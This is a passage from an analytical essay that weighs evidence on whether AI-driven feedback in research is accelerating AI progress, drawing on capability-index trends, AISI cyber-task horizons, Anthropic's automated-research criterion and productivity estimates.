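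Economic theory allows for such a path. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) show that for growth to be faster than exponential, the feedback between fields of research, together with the feedback from higher output to research funding, must outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Companies haven't fully automated software research, but if they did in 2028, the simulated singularity would come by 2034, and the benchmark record of 2024 to 2026 might show hardly any sign of it.

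### Feedback that cannot sustain itself

Feedback could also be real but too weak to keep accelerating progress without more chips and researchers. How this would look depends on its strength. Suppose that each extra ECI point raises research effort by a fraction u, that the other research inputs triple every year, and that training compute grows 4.5-fold. In the equations of Cunningham and colleagues, the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency then eventually grows each year by

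g = (1.10 + 1.50 G) / (1 − G), where G = 6.5u.

1.10 and 1.50 are the natural logarithms of 3 and 4.5. The index rises by 6.5 × (g + 1.50) points a year, which is 17 points without feedback. If u is 3%, the rate eventually reaches 21 points a year. That increase of about a quarter is too small to distinguish from a constant rate using the present record. If u is 9%, the rate reaches about 41 points a year. The increase would be clear once progress had settled at the new rate, although the feedback would still not sustain itself. As u approaches 15%, G approaches 1, where the formula has no finite answer.

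| Hypothesis | What it predicts | Verdict | What the verdict assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constant rate since 2023 | A straight line from GPT-4 to Astra | Fails | The ECI's scale is roughly even |
| AI feedback caused the 2024 speed-up | A steeper line after 2024, as other causes would also produce | Very unlikely, though not because of the curve | AI gave researchers little help before 2025 |
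| Progress doubled in January 2026 | About 15 extra points a year | Fails from April 2024, borderline from o1 | The jump of late 2024 belongs in the baseline |
| Progress doubled in July 2026 | 2.5 extra points by early September | Stands | One new score can be off by several points |
| The slope rises smoothly and diverges after 2030 | Slight curvature that a test would probably miss | Stands | The jump of late 2024 was a separate event |
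| Feedback is too weak to sustain itself | Anything from no visible change to a much steeper line | Stands if the feedback is weak | Companies keep adding chips and researchers |

### Mythos Preview on two scales

Some claims of an acceleration in 2026 depend on one or two models. The best-known claim concerns Mythos Preview. Todd calculates that the model represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version of the ECI. On Epoch AI's version, it seemed close to the trend.

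Epoch AI had not scored Mythos Preview, so the second result comes from converting Anthropic's numbers. The technology writer Ramez Naam published the chart, and the converted score was about 161. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models was at about 159.6 in early April 2026, so Mythos Preview was only about 1.4 points ahead of it. Todd says 161 is probably slightly too high, because Anthropic had tied its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

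The two results are compatible because they come from the same data but use different baselines. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its own earlier models, while Naam's chart compares it with the whole industry. If a point is worth about the same on both scales, Anthropic's earlier trend would have reached about 155 in April. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend. Roughly 4.4 of those points closed the gap to the industry's trend line, and the other 1.4 put the model above it.

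Naam's chart is therefore good evidence against a sudden acceleration of the industry as a whole. The best objection is that feedback would probably start inside one company, and an industry-wide trend line might not show it. A company that is catching up is still improving faster than it was before.

Extra training compute, like catching up, could explain the jump without feedback. Todd notes that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. If its training compute also grew fivefold, the 6.5-point rule would give a gain of about 10 points, which is more than enough to explain the jump. Two months of normal growth would give less than 2 points, and no company could repeat a fivefold increase every two months. Todd considers luck, catching up and extra compute more plausible than feedback, though he doesn't rule feedback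 out.

### Britain's cyber tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of hacking task, measured in an expert's working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its new estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends.

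Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 together are better evidence than a single surprising model, because different companies built them. But both took the same tests, which had become too easy for them. Only six tasks take an expert 8 hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, so the upper ends of their estimated horizons are very uncertain.

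AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit makes models easier to compare, but it holds recent models back more because they make better use of extra tokens. The estimated trend therefore depends partly on the size of the limit.

To check whether any single model determined the trend, AISI left out each model in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This supports the trend before Mythos Preview, but not the apparent break after it. AISI says it is "too early to tell" whether a faster trend has begun. It also calculated that including Mythos Preview shortens the doubling time of METR's 80% horizons for software tasks only from 4.2 months to 4.

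The gain in hacking ability was real. A later version of Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, including one that no model had completed before. An earlier version had done worse in AISI's tests, so capability can rise between the release dates that these trends depend on. But hacking is a narrow skill, so the gain is weak evidence of faster AI progress in general.

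### Anthropic's doubling criterion

Evidence from inside the companies bears more directly on feedback. Under Anthropic's written threshold for automated research, a model qualifies if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by fitting roughly two years of progress into one. The second condition counts only acceleration caused by AI.

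Anthropic uses its capability index to rule out such an acceleration, arguing that AI can't be accelerating general capabilities if they aren't accelerating at all. This inference works reasonably well for a doubling that has lasted a year, but not for one that began two months ago, and a slowdown in another input can hide feedback for longer. Suppose AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, adding 7 points a year to the index's growth, while the yearly growth of training compute fell from 4.5-fold to twofold. Slower compute growth would take away more than 5 of those points, so the index would speed up by only about 2 points a year.

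The criterion is also harder to meet than it may sound. If compute contributes 10 points a year and algorithms contribute 7, AI would have to more than triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the total rate.

In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not meet the criterion, although its index had bent upward. It gave three reasons besides its interviews with staff. First, the bend reflected work done with earlier models, so it could not show what Mythos Preview would contribute. Second, staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but testing new ideas also takes computing power. Anthropic estimated that overall progress rose less than twofold. Third, several early reports that the model had made a major research contribution by itself proved overstated when examined. In some cases it had carried out a plan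 that a person had specified.

The April conclusion depended heavily on judgement. Mythos Preview had exceeded the top human thresholds in Anthropic's automated research tasks, so those tasks could no longer show that a model fell short. One of 18 surveyed employees thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Outsiders can check little of this. For an earlier risk report, in February, Anthropic had shown METR some results of its internal monitoring for acceleration but did not publish them.

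In July, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5, which it judged about as good at AI research as the later Mythos 5. Neither finding rules out a smaller contribution from AI.

### How strong the loop is

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback itself. In their calibration, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

- the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort
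- the increase in research effort from one more ECI point
- the 6.5 points by which the index rises when efficiency multiplies by e.

They set the return to research at 1, because both efficiency and research effort seem to have roughly tripled each year. One more ECI point must then raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

To estimate the actual increase, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave no help at the start of this period and made researchers four times as productive by the end. Since 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4, productivity rose by about 9% per point. That is below the threshold, but they think the true figure has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

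The 9% is probably too high for the period it covers, because it is calculated as if fourfold productivity meant fourfold research effort. Research also depends heavily on computing power. One estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training a model. If labour also accounts for a third of research effort, quadrupling labour productivity raises the total only 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

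The threshold is uncertain too. Another estimate in their review puts growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research effort, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, so an increase of 9% would exceed it. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster and efficiency isn't, the return is lower and the threshold is higher. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft.

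Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls the meaning of the fourfold productivity figure unclear. Redwood, which works on AI safety, suggests reading it literally to mean that Anthropic would gain as much from AI as if every technical employee did four hours of work for each hour they do now. According to Todd, Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt puts the true increase in labour productivity at about 1.6-fold. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog* that the evidence Anthropic published in June 2026 shows only faster coding under human control. But faster coding still strengthens the loop if it lets researchers run more experiments, and how much depends on the share of the research it speeds up.

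### Where the evidence agrees and clashes

The benchmark record up to early 2026 is consistent with these estimates. Todd expects a 1.6-fold increase in labour productivity to speed up AI progress about 1.2-fold. That would add about 3 points a year to the ECI, less than half the smallest increase a test could reliably detect. The feedback could therefore be real even though the chart looks ordinary.

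Anthropic and Todd disagree more about how productivity turns into progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress through this channel would take about a 40-fold productivity gain, roughly ten times the gain it had observed. If progress rises with a fixed power of productivity, Todd's figures imply that a sixfold gain would be enough. On the same assumption, a fourfold gain would speed up progress about 1.7-fold on Todd's figures and 1.3-fold on Anthropic's estimate. A 1.7-fold speedup starting in January 2026 should have shown up in the full series of records, but a 1.3-fold speedup would not have.

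METR's November study conflicts with the lower estimates. If Anthropic is improving twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace about 1.8-fold, which is close to Anthropic's own criterion for a dramatic acceleration. That speedup would require a productivity gain of more than 20-fold under Anthropic's April estimate, or about 4.5-fold under Todd's figures. METR gave little weight even to staff estimates of up to 12-fold, so either progress depends more on productivity than Anthropic assumed, or AI contributes in ways that a survey of employees misses. The difference could also reflect timing, since Anthropic's assessments date from April and July and METR's figure is for October. METR's figure is also very uncertain.

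The public record can't settle this dispute. OpenAI set 13 of the 17 ECI records, so the series mostly follows OpenAI's progress, and METR's estimate includes Anthropic models that were not yet public.
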